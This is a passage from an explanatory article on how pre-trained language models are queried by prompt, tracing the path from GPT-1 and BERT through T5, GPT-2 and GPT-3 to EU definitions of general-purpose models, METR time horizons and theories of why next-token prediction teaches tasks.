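# Pre-trained language models as general-purpose systems queried by prompt

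## What does it mean to query a pre-trained language model?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is. People use it by writing an opening whose likely continuation is what they want. For example, the most likely word after "The capital of France is" is "Paris". The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. One such network can translate, summarise, classify and write code, and a user switches between these tasks just by changing the input text, called the prompt. Querying a model means giving it a prompt and using some of what the network computes, without changing its parameters.

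### Tokens and probabilities

Before the network processes text, separate software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the list's usual size as 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The entries include common words such as "the" and "democracy", prefixes such as "re", and punctuation marks. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, "123" may be one token and "124" two, and Krishnamurthy attributes some of the models' trouble with arithmetic to this.

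For any sequence of tokens the network computes one raw score z for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each result is positive and together they add up to 1. This is the next-token distribution, and everything a user gets from the model comes out of it. Longer stretches of text need only multiplication, because the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

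P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigned "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "film" 0.01 after "The", and "dragged" 0.002 after "The film". The three words together would then have a probability of one in a million. The formula is an identity of probability theory and requires no assumptions about language. The model supplies the factors. In each factor, the tokens to the right of the bar are the context, or prompt. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) uses the two words interchangeably.

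### Pre-training, post-training and the context window

Pre-training sets the network's parameters, which start out as useless numbers. The training program takes a passage from a very large body of text, computes the probability that the network gives to each actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. The goal is to minimize the sum of −log P(actual next token) over the whole corpus. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Krishnamurthy gives the size of a modern corpus as 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

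A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, which is not always what the user wants. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may reply "Paris", or it may produce another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Developers therefore usually add a later stage, post-training, to turn the base model into an assistant. People write example answers or rank the model's own attempts, or an automatic checker such as a compiler rewards the correct ones, and the training program adjusts the parameters accordingly. The parameters are then fixed again. The assistant still computes one next-token distribution after another, extending a sequence that begins with the user's message.

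The length of that sequence is limited by the context window, the largest number of tokens that the network can take into account at once. The prompt and the answer so far both count towards it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of print. Krishnamurthy puts the typical figure now at around 100,000, and some systems accept a million or more. Because the parameters are fixed, a user can give the network new information only through the window. A chatbot can refer back to a remark from ten minutes ago because the software around it sends the earlier conversation along with each new message.

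### Sampling an answer and scoring candidate answers

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, and gives a model this prompt:

```
Review: The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are worse.
Sentiment:
```

Suppose also that the next-token distribution gives "negative" a probability of 0.62 and "positive" 0.08. The remaining 0.30 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including "mixed", "bad", the first token of "2/5", and a line break. All the numbers in this example are invented.

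One way to get an answer is to sample. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Over a hundred runs, about 62 continuations would begin with "negative" and about eight with "positive". The other thirty or so would begin with other tokens, and somebody would have to decide what they meant. Users can adjust how random the draw is with the temperature τ, a number by which the software divides every raw score before the softmax. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the network's own, and the odds of "negative" against "positive" are 0.62 to 0.08, or about 8 to 1. At τ = 0.5 the odds are squared, to about 60 to 1. As τ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

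The other way is to score. Here the model never writes anything. The user fixes the admissible answers in advance, looks up their probabilities, and takes the higher one. To express the result as a choice between the two words alone, one divides each by their sum:

negative: 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.08) = 0.89  
positive: 0.08 / (0.62 + 0.08) = 0.11

The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* sets up sentiment classification this way, by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the same prompt. The 0.89 is conditional on the answer being one of those two words, so it leaves out the probability given to other tokens. If the model had given "negative" 0.0062 and "positive" 0.0008, the division would still yield 0.89, even though more than 99% of the probability was on other tokens.

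Most answers are longer than one token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop a popular program for testing models, set out the procedure. The program joins the prompt x and a candidate answer y into one sequence, runs the network over it once, picks out the probability of each token of y at its place, and adds the logarithms:

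log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

It does the same for every candidate and chooses the one with the highest total. Each candidate needs only one run because the network computes a distribution at every position of its input, not only the last.

Comparing total probabilities favours short answers, since each further token multiplies in another number below one. If "bad" has a probability of 0.10 and "not worth the ticket" consists of four tokens at 0.5 each, for a total of 0.0625, "bad" wins. If one divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, the longer answer wins, at 0.5 per token against 0.10. Brown and colleagues used the per-token version for most of their multiple-choice tests. On a few, they instead divided the probability of a candidate by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are likely whatever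 the question was. This can also change the outcome. If the model gives "negative" 0.40 and "positive" 0.04 after the word "Sentiment:" with no review before it, and adding the review raises "negative" by a factor of 1.55 and "positive" by a factor of 2, the corrected answer is "positive". Biderman and colleagues complain that papers often leave such choices unreported.

*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one pass through the network per candidate for scoring and one per output token for sampling, though in the film example a single pass covers both words because they are in the same distribution. But the choice between the methods usually depends on the model and the purpose. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, scoring is more common for models fresh from pre-training, which lack a question-and-answer format, while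 testers of post-trained models normally let the model write and then check whether the answer matches. Biderman and colleagues add that scoring can rank weak models that could not produce a usable answer. Sampling is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it lets the model write out some working before answering. However, a program must then find the answer in the prose. A checker that accepts only the single word "negative" will reject "I'd call this one negative", even though that answer is correct.

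### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

The film prompt above leaves a good deal unsaid, including which words will do as answers. A user can state the task in words:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are worse.
Sentiment:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt, because it contains no worked examples. A worked example in a prompt, an input together with its output, is a demonstration, and a prompt with one of them is one-shot:

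```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: I left the cinema grinning.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are worse.
Sentiment:
```

With several, it is few-shot:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: I left the cinema grinning.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I would like to have back.
Sentiment: negative

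Review: A small story, beautifully acted.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are worse.
Sentiment:
```

The terms come from Brown and colleagues, who typically put between 10 and 100 demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, as many as GPT-3's context window would hold. The prompt's writer can choose the layout. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints an illustration from Brown and colleagues in which an arrow links "sea otter" to "loutre de mer", then another arrow follows "cheese" and the model has to supply the French. Demonstrations are useful partly because instructions can be vague about format. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, which even a person might not know how to lay out without having seen one.

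Demonstrations are additional tokens in the text on which the network conditions its prediction. The user has replaced P(negative | review) with P(negative | instruction, demonstrations, review), and the same parameters yield a different distribution. Adapting to a task in this way is called in-context learning, though Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns anything new or recognises a pattern from its training. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no demonstrations, but the pre-training text may have contained thousands, so the task is not necessarily new to the model.

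Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. Someone collects labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues, and trains the model further on them. The result is a second model that can label a review without instructions or demonstrations. A few-shot prompt has no lasting effect on the model, so classifying a thousand reviews with the prompt above means including the same three demonstrations a thousand times, and they take up part of the context window each time. But the user needs only three examples instead of several thousand, and can switch to another task by writing a different prompt.

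### Two senses of "black box"

People often describe language models as black boxes, which can mean two different things. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box, for machine learning in general, as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps private.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can sell a service that takes in prompts and returns text, and withhold the parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of how outsiders might audit AI systems, treats the ability to query a model and view its outputs as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and counts access to the log-probabilities as a separate form. Scoring, one of the methods above, requires the probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that many paid services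 did not supply them. Where a service returns only text, a customer can still estimate a probability by asking repeatedly. A hundred samples at temperature 1 would give an estimate of 0.62 for "negative", give or take about 0.05, but a candidate with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly never appear. Choi and colleagues, who used GPT-3 through such a service and ruled out both fine-tuning and any look at the network's internal quantities, observed that their control over its predictions then depended entirely on the choice of prompt.

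A language model remains opaque even when its developers publish its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the network, obtain every probability, fine-tune it, and inspect each intermediate number as it processes a prompt. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this white-box access. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, stores a column of 4,096 unlabeled numbers for each token, according to Krishnamurthy. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) attributes the difficulty to how such systems are built, because developers have only limited influence over how the system solves its problem. For example, no programmer wrote a rule for telling a bad review from a good one, so nobody can look that rule up.

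An open-weight model is therefore a black box only in the sense that it is opaque. A model behind a paid service is a black box to its customers in both senses, because it is opaque and they lack access to its internals. The engineers who built it have full access, but it is still opaque to them.

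## How did one model come to replace a separate system for each task?

Before about 2018, a team that wanted software to translate documents and to sort film reviews normally built two systems, each with its own network design, form of output and collection of labelled examples. By 2020 a single model could attempt both jobs, because researchers had found ways to drop the special design, then the special output, and finally the training on labelled examples. These efforts overlapped, and the main papers all appeared within two years.

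### A shared network design

Word vectors were an early component that different systems could share. A program computes a list of numbers for each word from a large amount of unlabelled text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A developer could start from these lists when building a translator or a classifier, but still had to design the network that processed them. For example, systems that answered questions about a passage often encoded the question and the passage separately, then compared them using a component that a review classifier would not need. A word also had the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" had one vector for both its river and money meanings. ELMo, a system from early 2018, computed vectors that depended on the whole sentence, using one language model that ran forwards and another that ran backwards. Developers still fed these vectors into a network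 designed for one task.

In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, reused the whole pre-trained network instead. Their model, now known as GPT-1, was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. To adapt it to a task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned all the parameters on labelled examples. They joined inputs with several parts into one sequence. For textual entailment, where a system must judge whether one sentence follows from another, they put a special token between the two sentences. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. When they trained the same network on the labelled examples without pre-training, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so the transformer design cannot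 explain the whole gain.

Radford and colleagues also tested the pre-trained network without fine-tuning. For film reviews, they added the word "very" to the end of each review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, which is a zero-shot query with scoring. Results on this and similar tests improved steadily during pre-training. But the team presented this as a clue to why pre-training helped, and still relied on fine-tuning for their main results.

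Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters. Turning it into a two-label classifier added only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights in a new output layer, and fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

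But a company with nine tasks would still need nine fine-tuned sets of 340 million parameters, and labelled examples for each task. The GLUE datasets ranged from about 2,500 to 392,000 examples. The output layers also differed between tasks. A classifier scored each label, while a question-answering model estimated, for each word of a passage, how likely the answer was to start or end there.

### A shared output format

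A network can do without the separate output layers if it writes every answer as text. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) did this for ten tasks by turning them all into question answering. Each example in its benchmark, decaNLP, has a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question asks for a German version. For sentiment, the context is a review and the question asks whether it is positive or negative. Because the question specifies the task, the network does not need a separate component for each one. It writes the answer word by word, taking each word from the context, the question or a fixed vocabulary. Copying from the question is useful for classification because the question often contains the possible labels.

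McCann and colleagues trained one network on all ten tasks, with about 1.9 million labelled examples in total, and compared it with copies trained on one task each. On reading comprehension the joint network did almost as well, at 74.3 against 75.5. On extracting stated facts from a passage, such as who illustrated a book, it did much better, at 34.7 against 15.6. But it did much worse on translation, at 13.7 against 25.5, and on writing database queries, at 58.7 against 72.6. Sharing one set of parameters therefore hurt performance on some tasks, at least at this scale, and the network could still learn only from tasks for which somebody had collected examples.

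T5, a Google model from October 2019, combined text answers with large-scale pre-training. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) put a short label for the task in front of each input. For example, they trained the model to answer "translate English to German: That is good." with "Das ist gut." Even numerical answers became text. For a test that asks how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5, they rounded the correct scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write strings such as "2.6". A model that writes free text can also give an invalid answer, such as "hamburger" in reply to an entailment question. Raffel and colleagues would have marked such an answer wrong, but they never saw a trained model give one.

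The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters. In the standard version of their experiments, Raffel and colleagues still fine-tuned it separately for each task or collection of tasks. Without pre-training, the standard version's score fell from 80.9 to 50.3 on SQuAD, a reading test, but stayed at 39.8 on English-to-French translation, which had a very large set of labelled examples. So pre-training mattered most where labelled data was scarce. This raised the question of how well a pre-trained model would do with no labelled training data.

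### GPT-2 and the attempt to do without task-specific training

In February 2019, eight months before T5, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which tested a larger successor to GPT-1 without fine-tuning it. They doubted that anyone could extend the decaNLP approach very far by hand, since the two most ambitious projects of that kind had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training objective. But web pages already contain examples of people doing tasks. An article may, for instance, quote a French politician and then translate the quote into English. They hypothesized that a large enough model would pick up such tasks while learning to predict the text.

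For this, the team wanted varied text of reasonable quality. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough but full of unintelligible material. So they collected pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site, and kept only links that had received at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. After removing duplicates, they had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They then trained four models, from 117 million parameters, the size of GPT-1, to 1.5 billion, and called the largest GPT-2.

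The best result came from CoQA, a test in which a system answers a series of questions about a passage. The researchers gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and the characters "A:", and took whatever it wrote next as the answer. It scored 55 F1. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. It combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's words that are in the answer (recall):

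F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Charles Darwin" and the model writes "Darwin", precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale of 0 to 100. GPT-2's score of 55 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs from CoQA. Humans scored 89, and a system based on BERT was already close to that. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

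Other results were much weaker. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. On the usual measure of word overlap, the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences chosen at random from the article. Still, removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the prompt did change the model's behavior. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions typed into Google, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest of the four models got no more than 1%, about the same as always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Systems that could look up documents scored between 30% and 50%.

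For Natural Questions and translation, the prompt also included example pairs to show the model what kind of answer to give. Radford and colleagues called all of these tests zero-shot because they had not changed the model's parameters, though prompts with several pairs would later be called few-shot. The researchers described GPT-2's zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able". But scores tended to rise with model size, and even the largest model could have learned more from WebText, because its predictions were still improving when training stopped.

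### GPT-3

OpenAI next tested whether scaling up GPT-2 would be enough. Brown and colleagues kept its design with minor changes and trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled text of known quality. Most of the rest came from books and an enlarged version of WebText, and 3% came from Wikipedia.

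Brown and colleagues ran each test zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. For the few-shot runs, they drew the demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, at random from the benchmark's training set. The table compares some of the 175-billion-parameter model's results with those of the best fine-tuned systems they cite. Scores for CoQA and QuAC are in F1, and the others are in per cent correct.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
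|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| QuAC (teacher-student dialogue) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (middle-school exams) | 58.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 93.1 |
| RACE (high-school exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result is the most striking, because the fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% could search an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 relied only on its parameters. The best fine-tuned system without search scored 60.5%. GPT-3 also improved on GPT-2, raising the zero-shot score on CoQA from 55 to 81.5 and the score on Natural Questions with examples in the prompt from 4.1% to 29.9%. Some test questions had leaked into the training text, but Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on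 most datasets.

Larger models also gained more from demonstrations. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. One example is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had often continued the sentence sensibly with a word that could not have ended it, because nothing in the prompt indicated that only one word was missing. Brown and colleagues therefore presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with completed examples first. This raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Even GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

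Demonstrations did little for some other tasks. GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and the team could not find a phrasing that worked well. On ANLI, a set of entailment questions chosen because existing models got them wrong, the seven smaller models scored about 33%, the level of chance, even with demonstrations. In the hardest round, GPT-3 with demonstrations closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. On QuAC, it scored 13 points below a baseline built with ELMo.

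The RACE results are more informative because GPT-1 was tested on the same benchmark. Radford and colleagues reported in 2018 that GPT-1, after fine-tuning, correctly answered 62.9% of the middle-school questions and 57.4% of the high-school ones. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters and was given demonstrations in its prompt, but it scored lower on both. In 2020, prompting a model was therefore often less effective than training one for a particular task, when labelled data was available.

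GPT-3's advantage was that one unchanged model could attempt all of these tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it averaged 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

### Selling access through an API

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. On June 11, 2020, it announced an application programming interface (API), a service that lets other companies' software send it requests over the internet. OpenAI (2020) described the API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface for "virtually any English language task", unlike AI systems designed for a single use. Customers could "program" it by giving a few examples of what they wanted, though OpenAI warned that success would vary with the complexity of the task.

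The film-review prompt from the previous section could become a product. A website stores the instruction and the three demonstrations as a template. When a visitor submits a review, the site's code adds it to the end of the template, sends the text to the API, and checks whether the reply is "positive" or "negative". If the site's owner also wants summaries, a programmer writes a second template. The owner does not need to own the computers that run the model, and each new feature requires only a prompt, some ordinary code, and a payment to OpenAI for each use.

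VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* listed the companies that had tried the service before its launch, including Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet, the search company Algolia, the legal-research company Casetext and Replika, which makes a companion chatbot. All were building on the same service. OpenAI called the API its first commercial product and said a few months later that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. It also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

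The economics depended on OpenAI training the model once and spreading the expense over all its customers. Using the same model also meant that customers shared its weaknesses and could not fix them by changing its design. This dependence is one reason such models were soon given a collective name.

### "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model"

In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. The researchers chose "foundation" because other systems are built on such a model and because the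 model is incomplete by itself. They counted BERT as an example, even though it needs fine-tuning before it can classify a review. Under this definition a model is general if many systems can be built from it, even if it can't respond usefully to a typed request before it is adapted.

European law puts more weight on what the model itself can do. Article 3(63) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies must also be able to build the model into a variety of other systems. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *General-purpose AI models*, contrasts such models with specialised ones, such as a model trained only to spot faulty components on a production line.

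The words "significant" and "competently" leave much to judgement, so the legislators and the European Commission supplied some measurable signs. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would qualify on this basis, although its creators considered it unusable for most tasks without further training.

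The Commission later gave a different indicator, in guidelines that it adopted on July 18, 2025. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these were part of the preparation for duties on model providers that began to apply on August 2. The guidelines look to the amount of computation used in training, and set an indicative threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per training token. For GPT-3 this gives:

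6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

So GPT-3 would be above the threshold. GPT-2 would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to reach it by the same rule, far more than WebText contained. Training computation is easier to check than competence but is only a proxy for it. A company could use 10²³ operations to train a model that does one thing well, and a smaller, better-trained model could be more versatile than GPT-3.

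### Long tasks with tools

In 2020 most uses of GPT-3 consisted of one prompt and one completion. Developers now also have models work through tasks that take hundreds of steps, using software around the model called a harness. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix. The harness puts the request into the context window, along with a description of the available tools, such as a command for opening files and another for running tests. The model writes a command as text. The harness runs it, adds the result to the context, and queries the model again. This continues, with the model's parameters unchanged, until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

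METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task these systems can handle. It records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. Task length means the time a person needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in a few minutes.

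In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% but left them far above GPT-4's. On May 8, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model would still fail about half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

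## Why would learning to predict text teach a model to do tasks?

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues gave a reason to expect that a model trained only to predict text would also learn to do tasks. Their argument holds in an idealised case, but it is harder to say how close real training comes to that case.

### The shared-minimum argument

A system that only translates English into French has to model P(output | input), the probability of each French sentence given the English one. A general system has to model P(output | input, task), because it might instead be asked to summarize the same English sentence or label its sentiment. As in decaNLP, words in the input can specify the task. A translation example then becomes a single sequence containing an instruction such as "translate to French", an English sentence, and its French translation.

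Suppose a developer trains a network on many such sequences. In supervised training, the loss counts only the French part. In next-token training it counts everything, but it splits into two terms:

−log P(instruction, English, French) = −log P(instruction, English) − log P(French | instruction, English)

The last term is the supervised loss. Averaged over the data, each term is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies. A network flexible enough to match them everywhere can minimize both terms at once, so minimizing the total also minimizes the translation term. This is what Radford and colleagues mean when they write that the global minimum of the prediction objective is also the global minimum of the supervised one.

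"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" acknowledges that this setting is somewhat simplified. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training. One likely reason is that the network also has to learn to predict the English sentences, which a model trained only to translate receives as input.

Web text differs from this setting in several ways. Pages rarely state a task before an example of it, so the network has to infer the task from hints such as "which translates as". It was only a hypothesis that the network would do so. A network that matches the frequencies of the text can also be wrong. If people online answered some question wrongly 30% of the time, a perfect predictor would give the wrong answers a total probability of 0.3. And minimizing the loss only constrains the network on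 contexts that occur in the text. A prompt with fifty made-up demonstrations may never have occurred, so the argument does not cover it.

Real training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the network may not yet have learned the tasks by then, because they take up so little of the text. For example, Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages from WebText, GPT-2's training text, and afterwards found only about 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model gives each French token a probability of 0.01 when it could give 0.5. Its loss on those tokens is 4.6 instead of 0.69, which raises its average loss over all the text by only 3.9 / 4,000, or about 0.001 per token. A model could therefore be very bad at French and still have a loss very close to the minimum.

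### From prediction error to task error

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, analysed what good but imperfect prediction guarantees. They considered only classification, which they treated as sentence completion. To classify a film review, it helps to add "This movie is" after it and look at the probabilities of next words such as "good" and "boring". Without the added text, one could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(", but most of the probability would go to words that start a new sentence, such as "The". A classifier can multiply each word's probability by a weight, positive for "good" and negative for "boring", and label the review favourable if the results add up to more than zero.

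Their theorem limits the loss of the best classifier of this kind:

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the model's average excess loss in predicting the next token, compared with perfect prediction. τ is the task loss that would remain even with perfect next-word probabilities. B is the largest weight the classifier needs, and it grows when words such as "good" are unlikely to come next. A prompt like "This movie is" makes those words more likely and so allows a smaller B, which could be why such prompts help. γ measures how much of the training text resembles the task's inputs, so it is 0.001 if film reviews make up a thousandth of the text.

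The formula also gives a weaker limit when text relevant to the task is rarer in the training data. With τ = 0, B = 2 and ε = 0.01, the task loss would be at most √0.08 = 0.28 if the training text consisted entirely of film reviews (γ = 1). With γ = 0.001, the limit rises to √80 = 8.9, which is useless because a classifier that ignores the review scores 1 under a common measure of loss (the hinge loss). To bring the limit back to 0.28, ε would have to fall to 0.00001. These figures describe the worst case, in which all of the model's prediction errors fall on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for errors that spread more evenly, but the theory does not determine how evenly a real model's errors spread.

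They also tested the sentence-completion idea on a small GPT-2. They trained a classifier on the model's next-word probabilities for about 30 relevant words, using 6,900 labelled sentences from film reviews. It labelled 82.6% of new sentences correctly, or 85.4% when they added a prompt. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 91.4% without the prompt and 92.3% with it. So the next-word probabilities contained most of the information the task required, though extracting it took labelled examples. The theorem does not apply to tasks with longer answers, such as translation.

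Some later theories assume that pre-training worked. In them, each document has a hidden task behind it, and the model infers the task from the prompt. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that several of these theories require the model to match the distribution of language almost perfectly, which is hard to verify.

### Translations in the training text

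Researchers can test whether rare text matters by removing it. Translation is a convenient case because text that contains translations is fairly easy to recognise. For example, in one WebText passage that Radford and colleagues quote, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better.

GPT-2, given example sentence pairs in its prompt, scored 5 BLEU translating from English to French and 11.5 from French to English. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The score of 5 was slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. The best system that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5 from French to English. GPT-2's results still surprised the team, who had tried to remove all non-English text from the training data.

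Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used software to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then to pair sentences with similar meanings. Only 0.34% of the passages in the training data contained a translated sentence, but these yielded more than 30 million pairs. To check the pairs' quality, the team trained a conventional translation system on 3.3 million of the French-English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. Some pairs had labels such as "French:" before the sentences, which is how researchers usually format translation prompts.

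The team then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translations. Text with translations made up 0.5% of the training examples, and in the versions without it, the team used other bilingual text instead to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Parameters | Prompt | With translations | Without translations |
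|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Zero-shot | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | Five-shot | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | Zero-shot | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Five-shot | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its zero-shot score, and five demonstrations in the prompt did not make up for the missing text. Half a per cent of the text can therefore matter a great deal, even though it hardly affects the total loss. The larger model lost much less. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text that the software classified as English still scored 17.3 zero-shot. The software had missed some foreign text, and this model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of sparse and indirect evidence. If so, explicit translations may have mattered less for PaLM, but the team did not run the experiment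 at that size.

### Patterns that repeat within a passage

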